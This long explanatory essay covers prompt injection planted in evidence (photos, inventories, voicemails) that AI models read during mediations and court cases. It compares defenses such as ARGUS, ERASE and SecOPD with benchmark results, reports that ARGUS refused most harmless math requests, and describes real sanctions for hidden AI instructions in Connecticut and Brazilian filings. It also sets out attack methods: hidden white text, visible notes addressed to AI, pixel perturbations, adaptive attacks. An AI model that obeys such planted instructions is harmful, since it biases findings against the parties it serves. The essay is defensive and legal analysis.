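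*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) sets no limit on how much the pixels can change and requires only that the picture's quality not drop. Its remover makes repeated random changes and rejects those that lower the quality. This removes any watermark, given a reliable way to judge quality and to make changes that usually preserve it. The method suits generated pictures, where any good picture of a stained wall will do, but an exhibit has to show a particular wall. The random changes can replace the crack and the edge of the stain along with the watermark, unless the quality check covers those details.

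### When the instruction is the evidence

Information-hiding theory has begun to account for the meaning of signals. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) treats signals with the same meaning as equivalent and sets up the same kind of game, but leaves the exact capacity to future work. The theory still separates the hidden message from the file that carries it, whereas in some exhibits the same words are both the instruction and the evidence.

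A cleaning method that removed every instruction would also remove central evidence in some cases, because that evidence is grammatically an instruction. The tenant's best evidence, "don't worry about the wall", is one example. Others are a threatening note that orders a tenant to leave by Friday, a sign that tells residents to keep a fire door shut, and a voicemail that ends with "delete this".

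However closely a cleaner inspects a file, it cannot always tell from the file alone whether to remove an instruction. Suppose the landlord's photo shows a note addressed to AI systems, taped beside the stain. In the deposit dispute, the note is irrelevant and the cleaner should remove it. If the tenant later complains that the landlord tried to manipulate the mediation, the note is her main evidence and the cleaner should keep it. The file is the same in both cases, so a cleaner that receives only the file will treat the note the same way each time and make the wrong choice in one of them.

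The argument's weakest assumption is that the cleaner has only the file to work from. A mediator usually knows more, and could sort instructions by whom they address, who made them, when they were made, or whether people could see them.

A rule based on whom the words address keeps those meant for people involved in the events and removes those meant for the model. It handles the agent's remark and the taped note correctly. But an attacker can leave out the addressee and write that the tenant has accepted liability. "Delete this" addresses whoever is listening, which could include an AI agent with access to the mediator's files. Some genuine instructions also address machines. If the landlord's emails told AI assistants to send repair requests to a mailbox that nobody reads, the tenant might need that line to prove that the landlord ignored her.

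The date a text was made doesn't reliably show whether it is evidence or an instruction aimed at the mediator's model. A landlord could print a line for AI systems on every inventory he uses, years before any particular tenant moves out, so an instruction can predate the dispute and still target the model. A threat sent after the tenant complained is still evidence, even though it came after the dispute began. The parties may also disagree about when the pencil note beside "walls" was written.

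An instruction written by the party who files the exhibit deserves more suspicion than one written by the opponent. A tenant who files her landlord's threatening note, for example, is unlikely to have planted the threat. That reasoning depends on knowing the author, and the tenant could disguise her authorship by adding a sentence in a cloned voice to the agent's genuine voicemail. Authorship also can't separate the genuine terms in an inventory from a planted one if the landlord wrote both.

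Another possible rule is to remove only what people could not see or would overlook. This works best for perturbations. If nobody could perceive a perturbation at the time, nobody acted on it, so removing it loses evidence only in a dispute about tampering. The rule works badly for writing, because it would keep the taped note, which is easy to see, and could remove the faint pencil note, which is easy to miss and could decide the case. It would also leave in place the conspicuous text that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed most often.

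Each of these facts can help a mediator judge how suspicious an instruction is, but none can settle whether to remove it. For example, the fire-door sign in a photo of the hallway passes all four tests but is irrelevant to a deposit dispute. After a fire, the same sign could show that the landlord had warned the residents.

### Cleaning for a stated question

Once the mediator has written down the disputed question, there is a more useful test. Software can remove part of an exhibit if nothing that part might contain could change the correct answer, given everything that remains. For the deposit case and two related disputes, the test gives roughly these results:

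| Disputed question | What can go | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Was the wall already marked when the tenant moved in? | The taped note; inventory lines about unrelated items | The stain and its edge; the "walls" line; dates and signatures |
| Did the agent release her from paying? | Messages that concern neither the wall nor the deposit | The remark with its context, pauses and tone |
| Did the landlord threaten her? | Pictures of the wall, if the threat does not mention it | The whole threat, including its commands |
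| Did the landlord try to influence the model? | Very little | The taped note and the original pixel values |

For the first question, the mediator can crop the photo to the stain and the inventory to its heading, the "walls" line and the signatures. This removes the taped note regardless of what it says or whom it addresses, so nobody has to recognize it as an attack. Cropping by relevance also avoids the risk that a detector mistakes a genuine tenancy term for an injection.

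An instruction can still survive in the part of the evidence that cleaning keeps. The landlord might write across the stain, pencil an instruction on the "walls" line, or perturb the stain's pixels. Fixed questions would keep his words from the assessor but could not guarantee a true answer. No method can guarantee one about details fainter than twice the largest change he can make.

The test also depends on the question being asked. If the tenant argues halfway through that a leak caused the stain, a crack that runs toward the window becomes relevant, and the mediator has to return to the original and make a new working copy. If the tenant claims that the landlord staged or retouched the photo, the mediator can remove almost nothing, because traces of editing could be in any part of the file.

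## Can the model be made to use an exhibit without obeying it?

A model can often be made to use an exhibit without obeying it, at least when the model is small and open and the attacker has not prepared for the defense. In one set of tests, retrained models almost never followed instructions planted in pictures, videos or recordings, and they answered the user's questions about as well as on clean files. But the tests did not measure whether a planted instruction could still bias a finding, which is what the landlord in the deposit case wants.

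These defenses leave the exhibit intact, so the edge of the stain, the pencil note and the agent's tone all reach the model.

### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest defense is to tell the model not to obey the exhibit. Chen and colleagues, whose attack added a line of text to scanned documents, tried two such warnings. One told the model to treat text in images as data and never as commands. The other told it to use a software tool only if the user's own message asked for that, and to ignore instructions in the image. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still made the attacker's tool call:

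| Warning | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Use tools only at the user's request | 46 | 8 | 18 |

Both warnings stopped most attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, even though it included an example injection that closely resembled the attack's starting wording. The researchers did not test these warnings, or the other defenses they tried, against adaptive attacks.

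A warning can even make a model more likely to follow a planted instruction. When Lu and colleagues added a general caution about prompt injection to Kimi-Audio's standing instructions, the share of recordings in which the model followed the planted instruction rose from 16.6 to 34.4 percent, and its accuracy on the user's questions about those recordings fell from 45.6 to 7.5 percent. With pictures, the same caution cut the rate at which another model followed the attacker from 26.8 to 11.4 percent. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings can draw a model's attention to the planted instruction. A mediator would therefore have to test a warning on the particular model and type of exhibit.

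In the deposit case, a warning about tools is irrelevant if the model only recommends how to split the money. Telling the model to treat text in images as data could help against the taped note, but it would do little about a caption that calls the stain new, because the model may still accept the caption as true.

### Steering the model's internal activity

ARGUS, the defense that Lu and colleagues developed, intervenes while the model is producing its answer. Each layer of the model turns its input into vectors, and the researchers tested whether those vectors differ when the model follows the attacker instead of the user. They gave the model attacked files, followed either by the correct answer to the user's question or by the output the attacker wanted, and recorded the last vector $a$ in each layer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish the two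 cases:

$$P(a)=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the model is following the attacker. The probes were almost always right in most layers.

Because $w$ points from "following the user" toward "following the attacker", the software can push the vector the other way:

$$a'=a-\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

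Pushing hard (a large $\alpha$) stopped the attacks but also made the model worse at answering the user. ARGUS therefore combines several directions that separate the two cases, choosing the mix that best preserves correct answers. After the first piece of the answer, it pushes only as hard as needed, based on the probe.

Two more probes run, one before this step and one after. The first checks whether the file contains an injection, so that clean files pass through unchanged. The second checks whether the model is still following the attacker, and if so the software replaces the answer with a refusal. The whole process adds only a few milliseconds.

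In the tests by Lu and colleagues, models protected by ARGUS followed the planted instruction at most 0.1 percent of the time. With the defense, Kimi-Audio correctly answered 58.0 percent of the questions about attacked recordings, compared with 45.6 percent without it. On clean recordings, it answered 65.7 percent correctly.

Hong and colleagues got a much weaker result when they tried ARGUS on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. ARGUS again blocked nearly every attack on recordings, but accuracy under attack rose only from 25.9 percent without a defense to 33.1 percent. They were comparing ARGUS with their own method on a different model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

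They also found that ARGUS could refuse harmless requests unlike those used to build it. The version built on attacked recordings rejected 96.0 percent of the model's answers to school math problems that contained no attack. A mediator's questions about stains and promises would also differ from the requests used to build ARGUS, so it might refuse to discuss a genuine exhibit.

### When the model disobeys but the answer still shifts

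In the 3B audio test, the model with ARGUS followed the planted instruction in 0.1 percent of recordings, but it got about 67 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 41 percent on clean recordings. Some of those errors may have been refusals by the final check, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the planted instruction affected the model.

Hong and colleagues measured that effect more directly by comparing two versions of each file. One contained the injection, and in the other they had blanked it out. Let $Q$ be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of its answer when it receives the attacked file, and let $S$ be the same for the erased version. Their measure of dependence on the injection is

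$$D_{\text{inj}}=\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,S)+\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,Q)\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{R(v)}$$

The sum runs over every piece $v$ that could come next. If the injection makes no difference, $D_{\text{inj}}$ is zero. The researchers averaged it over all positions in the answers to 100 questions from their validation set, which is separate from the test set.

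With ARGUS, the 3B model stopped producing what the attacker asked for on audio, but the planted sentence still influenced most of what it wrote. Dependence was 5.15 with ARGUS, compared with 6.26 without a defense. Erasing the injection changed the most likely next piece of text at 72 percent of positions with ARGUS and at 67 percent without a defense.

A landlord would be satisfied if his sentence made the mediator's model somewhat more likely to call the stain new, even if the model didn't repeat the sentence.

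Such a shift can occur even when the dependence score is small. Suppose the erased photo gives a 40 percent chance of "new" and the attacked photo gives 55 percent, with "old" as the only alternative. At the position where the model writes that word, $D_{\text{inj}}$ is about 0.045. If the answer has 20 pieces and the other 19 don't change, the average is only about 0.002. A useful test for disputes would measure dependence at the word that states the finding, as well as over the whole answer.

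### Training on an erased copy

ERASE, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, trains the model to answer as if the instruction were absent. It uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked file and writes an answer. The teacher, which training does not change, receives the file with the injection blanked out. At each position in the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the next piece:

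$$\ell_t(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid\bar{x},y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ is the erased version, and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. The teacher is $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the student is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights that training can change. The overall loss averages these differences over each answer and then over the training files:

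$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ell_t(\theta)\right]$$

Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss. At positions where the injection made no difference to the original model, the two copies already agree at the start, so training on those positions doesn't directly change the student at first. This helps preserve the model's ability to use the rest of the file.

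On audio, giving the teacher the original clean file instead of one with the injection erased slightly improved accuracy under attack, from 60.1 to 61.0 percent, but damaged the model's ability to transcribe speech. Its word error rate was 22.1 percent, compared with 8.8 percent after training with erased files and 7.9 percent before training. Blanking the injection keeps the recording the same length, so the student learns to ignore the planted words without having to act as if the recording were shorter.

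The trained model no longer has to be told where an injection is, so a mediator could give it the landlord's photo without first finding the planted text.

### How the trained models compare

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use a similar method for text. Their student also writes an answer to an attacked input, and an unchanged copy scores that answer on a clean input. But the score covers only the piece $z_t$ that the student actually wrote at each position:

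$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t\mid\text{clean input})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\text{attacked input})$$

A negative score discourages a piece that the student rated as likely mainly because of the injection. ERASE compares the probabilities of every possible next piece, which gives it more information at each position.

An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a complete answer that follows the user over one that follows the attacker. Peng and colleagues point out that many responses follow both and so fit neither category. The attack by Chen and colleagues can produce such mixed responses.

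Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni with each of these methods and tested them on the benchmark built for ARGUS. The table shows the percentage of user questions answered correctly. The first column of figures is for clean files without a defense, and the others are for attacked files:

| Model and medium | Clean, no defense | No defense | ARGUS | Meta-SecAlign | SecOPD | ERASE |
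|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, audio | 60.6 | 25.9 | 33.1 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| 3B, pictures | 51.7 | 42.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| 3B, video | 38.0 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| 7B, audio | 66.6 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| 7B, pictures | 59.3 | 46.6 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| 7B, video | 38.3 | 27.4 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 39.4 |

Models trained with Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD or ERASE followed the attacker's instructions at most 0.2 percent of the time. SecOPD came within three percentage points of ERASE in every row and did better than ERASE on 7B audio. Each figure comes from 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about three points, so the evidence that ERASE is better than SecOPD is weak.

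ERASE also reduced the dependence score on 3B audio to 0.0095, compared with 0.43 for Meta-SecAlign. Hong and colleagues did not measure this score for SecOPD. The ERASE score is very low, but it is an average. If all the remaining influence in a 20-piece answer fell on the word "new", the chance of that word could still rise from 40 to 70 percent with an average this low. Nothing in the results suggests that this happens, but they don't rule it out.

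Hong and colleagues then tried 75 different instructions, such as translating the answer or adding an advertisement. The undefended 7B model followed these in 59.2 percent of recordings. For any model or medium, the rate was at most 0.4 percent with ERASE and at most 0.9 percent with SecOPD.

All these attacks tried to make the model do something that the user's question did not require. None contained a false claim about the picture or recording, such as a caption calling an old stain new. A developer could also blank out false captions during training, but the model might then learn to ignore captions in general. That would make it worse at using inventories, which consist almost entirely of written claims.

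The injections were also easy to separate from the evidence because each filled one contiguous region. If writing ran across the stain, blanking the writing would also blank part of the stain, and a model trained on such photos could learn to disregard evidence. If a perturbation covered the whole photo, blanking it would leave no usable copy for the teacher. A developer who added the perturbation for training could give the teacher the original photo instead, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

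### A low score can collapse under a better attack

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. Tests of Meta-SecAlign show why this matters. Peng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model that also accepts images, and attacked that model through text with increasingly strong methods. A simple adaptive attack succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases. They then used PISmith, which trains a separate language model to attack each defended model, and counted a case as a success if any of ten attempts worked. PISmith succeeded in 94.0 percent of cases, compared with 97.9 percent against the undefended model.

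SecOPD reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0 percent. This is strong evidence for training on each piece of an answer instead of on whole answers, but the test involved only text. In the benchmark of pictures, video and recordings, Meta-SecAlign looked almost as safe as SecOPD and ERASE. Attack success rates there were near zero for all three, so they don't show which defense would withstand an attacker who had prepared for it.

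Peng and colleagues have published their trained model, so a mediator could run it on an office computer. But a party could also test exhibits on the same model before filing them.

### What developers' own tests cover

A mediator who uses a commercial model can't retrain it or steer its vectors, so they have to rely on the developer's protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker. It also reports a test with Gray Swan, a security company, on 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads while writing code, using tools or operating a computer. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

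Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, also after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Since the two sources give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, their figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may not be comparable. None of these figures covers image injections separately, and the benchmark's three areas do not include recordings submitted as evidence. OpenAI's separate tests of image input check whether the model responds safely to prohibited requests, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

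Tests of agents that operate a screen come closer, because such agents often work from screenshots. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another. The rate after repeated attempts also matters, because a party who can rehearse can try many times.

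Newer models resist prompt injection much better in the browser. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Claude Opus 5. If those scenarios are independent and representative, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

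These are large improvements, but the Gray Swan tests that OpenAI describes check for harmful actions such as stealing data, deleting files or making unauthorized payments. A model could pass every one of these tests and still make an extra 15 findings in every 100 in the landlord's favor.

### A reader that cannot act

Software can also limit what happens if the model does obey. The reader from the earlier example, which turns an exhibit into text for a separate assessor, can run without access to tools, confidential messages or other files. Even if the reader then obeys the landlord's note, it has no means of acting on it.

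This protection works without anyone recognizing the attack or training the reader to resist it. However, the surrounding software must treat the reader's answer as data, because a free-form description could pass the landlord's instruction on to the next model.

Information-flow control allows more specific restrictions. Software labels each piece of data by its source and copies the label to anything derived from it. Before the system acts, ordinary code checks whether data with that label may influence the action. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to prevent indirect prompt injection in agents, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In a mediation, one rule could stop text derived from the landlord's exhibits from triggering a payment, and another could keep the tenant's confidential messages out of anything sent to the landlord.

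No such rule can protect the finding itself, because the parties supply the evidence and the evidence is supposed to influence the result. If the software prevented all data supplied by the parties from affecting the finding, the model would have nothing to base its decision on.

Isolation can still limit how far a biased reading spreads. If each exhibit has its own reader, an instruction in the landlord's photo can't affect how the model interprets the voicemail. Clusmann and colleagues found that without that separation, text in one medical image can change how a model reads the next. But isolated readers can't compare exhibits. The inventory reader may report a mark by the window, but it can't check whether the mark matches the stain in the photo. A reader that receives both files can check, but an instruction in either file can then affect its answer.

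Isolation also makes it easier to test how much a false answer would matter. In the earlier example, the inventory reader answers three fixed questions, so it can return only 27 possible reports. The mediator can keep everything else the same and ask the assessing model for a finding on each one. If the finding never changes, no attack on the inventory reader could have changed it. The mediator would need to run each report several times, because the model's answers vary.

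If the finding depends on whether the pencil note mentions a mark, the mediator knows to look at that line of the original scan. The photo is harder to check. Suppose the model finds for the landlord when the reader calls the stain fresh and for the tenant when it calls the stain old. The test shows that the outcome depends on this answer, but the mediator may not be able to judge the stain's age from the photo either. Isolation doesn't show whether the reader's answer came from the stain or from changes the landlord made to the pixels.

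## What may a mediator or court do with a party's exhibit?

A mediator or court can probably give a model an altered copy of an exhibit, as long as someone keeps the original and people can still consult it. Rules of evidence mainly govern what the parties submit to a court and rarely cover copies that a judge or mediator makes for software to read. Courts can punish a party who plants an instruction, as courts in Connecticut and Brazil did in 2026. A mediator can't, and may hold submissions that the other side never sees.

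### Hidden text in a Connecticut motion

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the medical company New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion that again asked for a default ruling, which the court had already denied. The motion contained tiny white text on a white page, instructing any AI system to agree with the filing and treat the earlier denial as an error. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's decision at length.

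Press accounts differ on the discovery and the type size. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, credits someone working for the court with the discovery and gives the type size as 3 points, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* gives it as 4. In the passages Berman quotes, the judge described the type only as "tiny-point".

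Spader warned Elliott about concealed text on 31 July and called a hearing for 4 August. Elliott then hid text in three more filings, according to the findings reproduced in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

The judge did not believe him. Elliott later told Koebler that either no AI would read the instruction and nobody would find it, or an AI would read it and the audit would have succeeded. He left out the outcome he had asked for, in which the AI sided with him. A harmless code word would have tested whether software was reading the file.

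Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and that Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He sanctioned Elliott anyway, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The hidden text could have misled any reader's AI tool, including that of the other side's lawyers.

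Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the opposing party does not receive and so cannot answer. He found that Connecticut's new court rules on AI, which deal with errors in AI output, did not cover this conduct, so he relied on the court's inherent authority. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that he also found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification required of everyone who files.

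Elliott may continue his lawsuit but must now file every pleading and exhibit on paper, in person. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird writes that paper filing prevents further injections because they are inherently digital. That is true of white text, which a printer leaves out, but light gray text on paper would survive the court's scan, an objection Elliott raised himself, as The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports. A printed photo of a taped note would survive scanning even more easily.

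### Whose AI did the Brazilian lawyers address?

On 12 May 2026 a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers over white text on a white background in a worker's claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the text contained instructions for an AI to deal with the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI assistant used by Brazilian labor courts, flagged the passage.

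The text's wording fits an instruction to the opponent's AI at least as well as one to the court's AI, which most accounts, including Mondaq's, describe as the target. In the translation in Smith's *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (2026), the text was an instruction to "contest" the petition superficially. Contesting a claim and challenging its documents are jobs for the defendant's lawyer, so a weak defense drafted by that lawyer's chatbot would have helped the worker. The worker's lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court and said they wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. This doesn't prove what they intended, but it makes the usual description doubtful.

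In another Brazilian case, the hidden text was much more clearly aimed at the court. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, a regional labor court, found white text hidden at the end of an appeal. The text asked for every request to be granted, which only a court can do. The court imposed a fine and called for ethical and criminal investigations.

Accounts also disagree about how the Parauapebas court calculated its fine. Tom's Hardware describes it as 10 percent of the award, and Mondaq as 10 percent of the amount in dispute, or about R$84,000 (US$16,000). OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso state bar association, values the claim at R$842,500.87. A tenth of that is R$84,250, so Mondaq's version is almost certainly correct.

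The court held the lawyers responsible because their client had neither the legal knowledge nor the access to alter the petition. The bar suspended both lawyers, but Centrum.cz reports that it lifted one lawyer's suspension after a technical check did not confirm that she had changed the electronic file. A mediator who found an instruction in the landlord's photo would also have trouble establishing who put it there, since a letting agent might have taken the picture and prepared the file.

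### Photos, recordings and visible notes

These cases all involved text in documents. There appears to be no reported case of a party planting an instruction in a photograph or a recording. In the closest case, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice imposed a fine of R$20,000, which Centrum.cz says concerned commands placed partly in a graphically altered page footer. It is unclear whether the footer was an image.

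Smith lists images among the possible hiding places, and thinks the other side's solicitor is the reader most likely to run a party's document through AI. In a December 2025 test described by Mondaq, researchers hid text in a document as a fabricated witness quotation. When someone asked vLex's AI legal assistant, Vincent, for the document's quotations, it reproduced the planted text and a fake login page appeared. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

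The checks that lawyers now recommend would miss most attacks in exhibits. Alston & Bird suggest copying a PDF's text into a plain text editor, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises lawyers to inspect filings and discovery material for invisible text. Copying the text reveals a hidden text layer, but not letters that exist only as pixels in a photo, let alone a perturbation.

It is also unclear how the Connecticut reasoning would apply to the landlord's taped note. The decision was based on concealment, and Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed AI tools in plain, visible words. The tenant can see the note and object to it, but in the tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed conspicuous text far more often than faint text. A court might still object that the landlord staged the photo. A dispute service could avoid the argument by barring parties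 from addressing AI systems in an exhibit, visibly or not.

A fine on the Brazilian scale would deter the landlord only if he expected to be caught. Suppose an instruction raises his chance of winning £600 from 40 to 55 percent, which is worth £90 on average. Ten percent of the sum in dispute is £60. If $d$ is the chance that someone catches him, and being caught costs him the fine and the advantage but not his original chance of winning, he still gains on average when

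$$(1-d)\times 90 > d\times 60$$

That is true whenever $d$ is below 60 percent. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed £810 to deter him. Losing the case as well would deter him more, but neither Elliott nor the Brazilian worker was penalised that way. Elliott may continue the case, and the worker won part of his claim after the defendant failed to respond.

### What evidence rules require of an altered exhibit

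The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally require the original of a writing, recording or photograph when a party wants to prove what it contains. Under Rule 1001, the "original" of a digital file includes any printout or other readable output that accurately reflects the information. Rule 1003 usually allows a duplicate, meaning an accurate reproduction, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

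A scan of the inventory reduced to half its resolution may reproduce the printed headings but lose the pencil note beside "walls". It would be unfair to use that copy against a tenant who relies on the note, but it might still be acceptable evidence of who signed the inventory.

A party must also authenticate an exhibit, which under Rule 901 means producing enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party claims. The landlord could testify that he took the photo on the day the tenant left. If he offered a cleaned version, he would probably also have to explain the cleaning and show that it gives accurate results.

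The chain of custody is the record of who held an exhibit and what they did to it. Gaps in this record often make an exhibit less persuasive without making it inadmissible. For digital files, people can record a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even a single pixel. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a digital copy this way instead of testifying. A matching hash shows that the mediator still has the file the landlord submitted, but not whether the landlord altered the photo beforehand.

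Forensic examiners have worked with altered copies for decades. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American body, advises them to preserve the original, process only a copy, and record the steps well enough for a similarly trained person to repeat them. Cropping and JPEG compression are easy to repeat from such a record, but a diffusion purifier's output can be reproduced only if the log also includes the random numbers it used.

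An English court would handle the deposit case less formally. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 allows a party to prove a document's contents with a copy, authenticated in whatever way the court approves, and the strict rules of evidence do not apply to small claims.

These rules all concern evidence offered to the court. If a judge's assistant software reads a compressed copy of a photo, and nobody has offered that copy, Rule 1003 doesn't obviously govern it. Fairness still matters, because the decision might depend on a version of the photo that neither party has seen.

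### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

In March 2024, a trial judge in King County, Washington, excluded an AI-enhanced video offered by Joshua Puloka, who was charged with murder over a 2021 shooting that killed three people. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone, and Puloka's lawyers wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with commercial AI software from Topaz Labs.

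The enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals, so the software had generated most of the pixels. The prosecution's forensic video analyst objected that the enhanced version did not faithfully show what the phone had recorded. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and that arguing over its hidden workings could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial. The original video remained available.

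A diffusion purifier has a different purpose, but it also generates new pixels. If a landlord offered a purified photo as evidence of a crack, a judge could exclude it for much the same reasons. The objection applies much less to a crop, because a crop adds nothing and anyone can check it against the original. *Puloka* is a trial court's ruling, so it binds no other court. It also involved a jury, which a mediation or small claim in England would not have.

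### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. It would apply Rule 702's reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's rules committee took public comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. A new rule then needs approval at several levels, including the Supreme Court, which must send it to Congress by 1 May of the year it takes effect. On that timetable, Rule 707 could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

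Even then, the rule would not apply to the deposit case, because it would bind only federal courts and concerns evidence that a party offers. It would probably cover the landlord offering a model's estimate of the stain's age as proof in a federal court. But if a mediator or judge used a model privately to read the exhibits, nobody would be offering its output as evidence.

### Submissions the other side never sees

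A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement and normally makes no findings, so formal evidence rules have little role in mediation. Arbitrators decide cases, but the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules do not require them to follow legal rules of evidence.

Parties in mediation can also tell the mediator things in confidence. If the landlord sends his photo only to the mediator, the mediator has to find any planted instruction without help from the tenant, who has the most reason to look for one.

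Private messages are a normal part of mediation, so the comparison with ex parte communication doesn't fit here. But Spader also wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and that reasoning still applies. A mediator who can't see the instruction is deceived even when the parties have agreed to keep secrets from each other.

If the mediator finds an instruction in a confidential photo, they may be unable to tell the tenant. The US *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* forbid passing on what a party disclosed in a private session without that party's consent. The standards allow a mediator to withdraw or end the mediation when a participant's conduct undermines it, but the tenant might never learn why.

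She could also struggle to prove the manipulation later. In US states that have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, a privilege protects what the parties communicate in mediation, with some exceptions. Evidence that was otherwise admissible stays admissible, so she could still demand the original photo in a lawsuit, but the doctored version that the landlord prepared for the mediator might be protected.

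The agreement to mediate could limit the model to exhibits that both sides have seen and have a person read the rest. If a confidential exhibit is too long for a person to read, the mediator could give it to a separate model instance that receives nothing from the other party.

### A procedure for the deposit dispute

The steps below combine existing rules and practice with proposals. Most become binding in a mediation only if the parties agree to them.

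| Step | Existing basis | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Save each file as received and record its hash | Normal practice for digital evidence | Mediators do the same |
| Ask for the camera file, paper inventory or saved voicemail if a party sent a lesser copy | Courts can order a party to produce it | Mediators ask, and note any refusal |
| Log every change to the working copy | Forensic guidance on image processing | The same log for copies that only a model reads |
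| Show both versions to both parties before the model reads anything | Courts give parties a chance to answer evidence | Parties may object to the cleaning; confidential exhibits need consent |
| Keep the prompt, the model's version and its answer | No general rule | A record that allows someone to repeat the run |
| Have a person inspect the original if the outcome depends on lost detail | The judge or arbitrator remains responsible for the decision | A fixed trigger for the inspection |
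| Ask the filer about any instruction, then redo the work without the affected output | Notice and a hearing, as in Connecticut | Mediators ask informally or withdraw |

The mediator crops the photo and the inventory to the relevant parts, and the log records the coordinates of each crop. But the service's software also halves the resolution of the inventory. The tenant compares the reduced copy with the original, sees that the pencil note is no longer visible and objects, so the mediator makes a full-resolution copy of that line. Without the comparison, the model might have reported that there was no note, and the tenant could have lost without knowing why.

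If she misses the change, it can still be caught when the mediator tests whether the assessing model's recommendation depends on the pencil note. If it does, the mediator reads the original scan or asks for the paper inventory. The mediator plays the voicemail itself, since the case may depend on the agent's tone.

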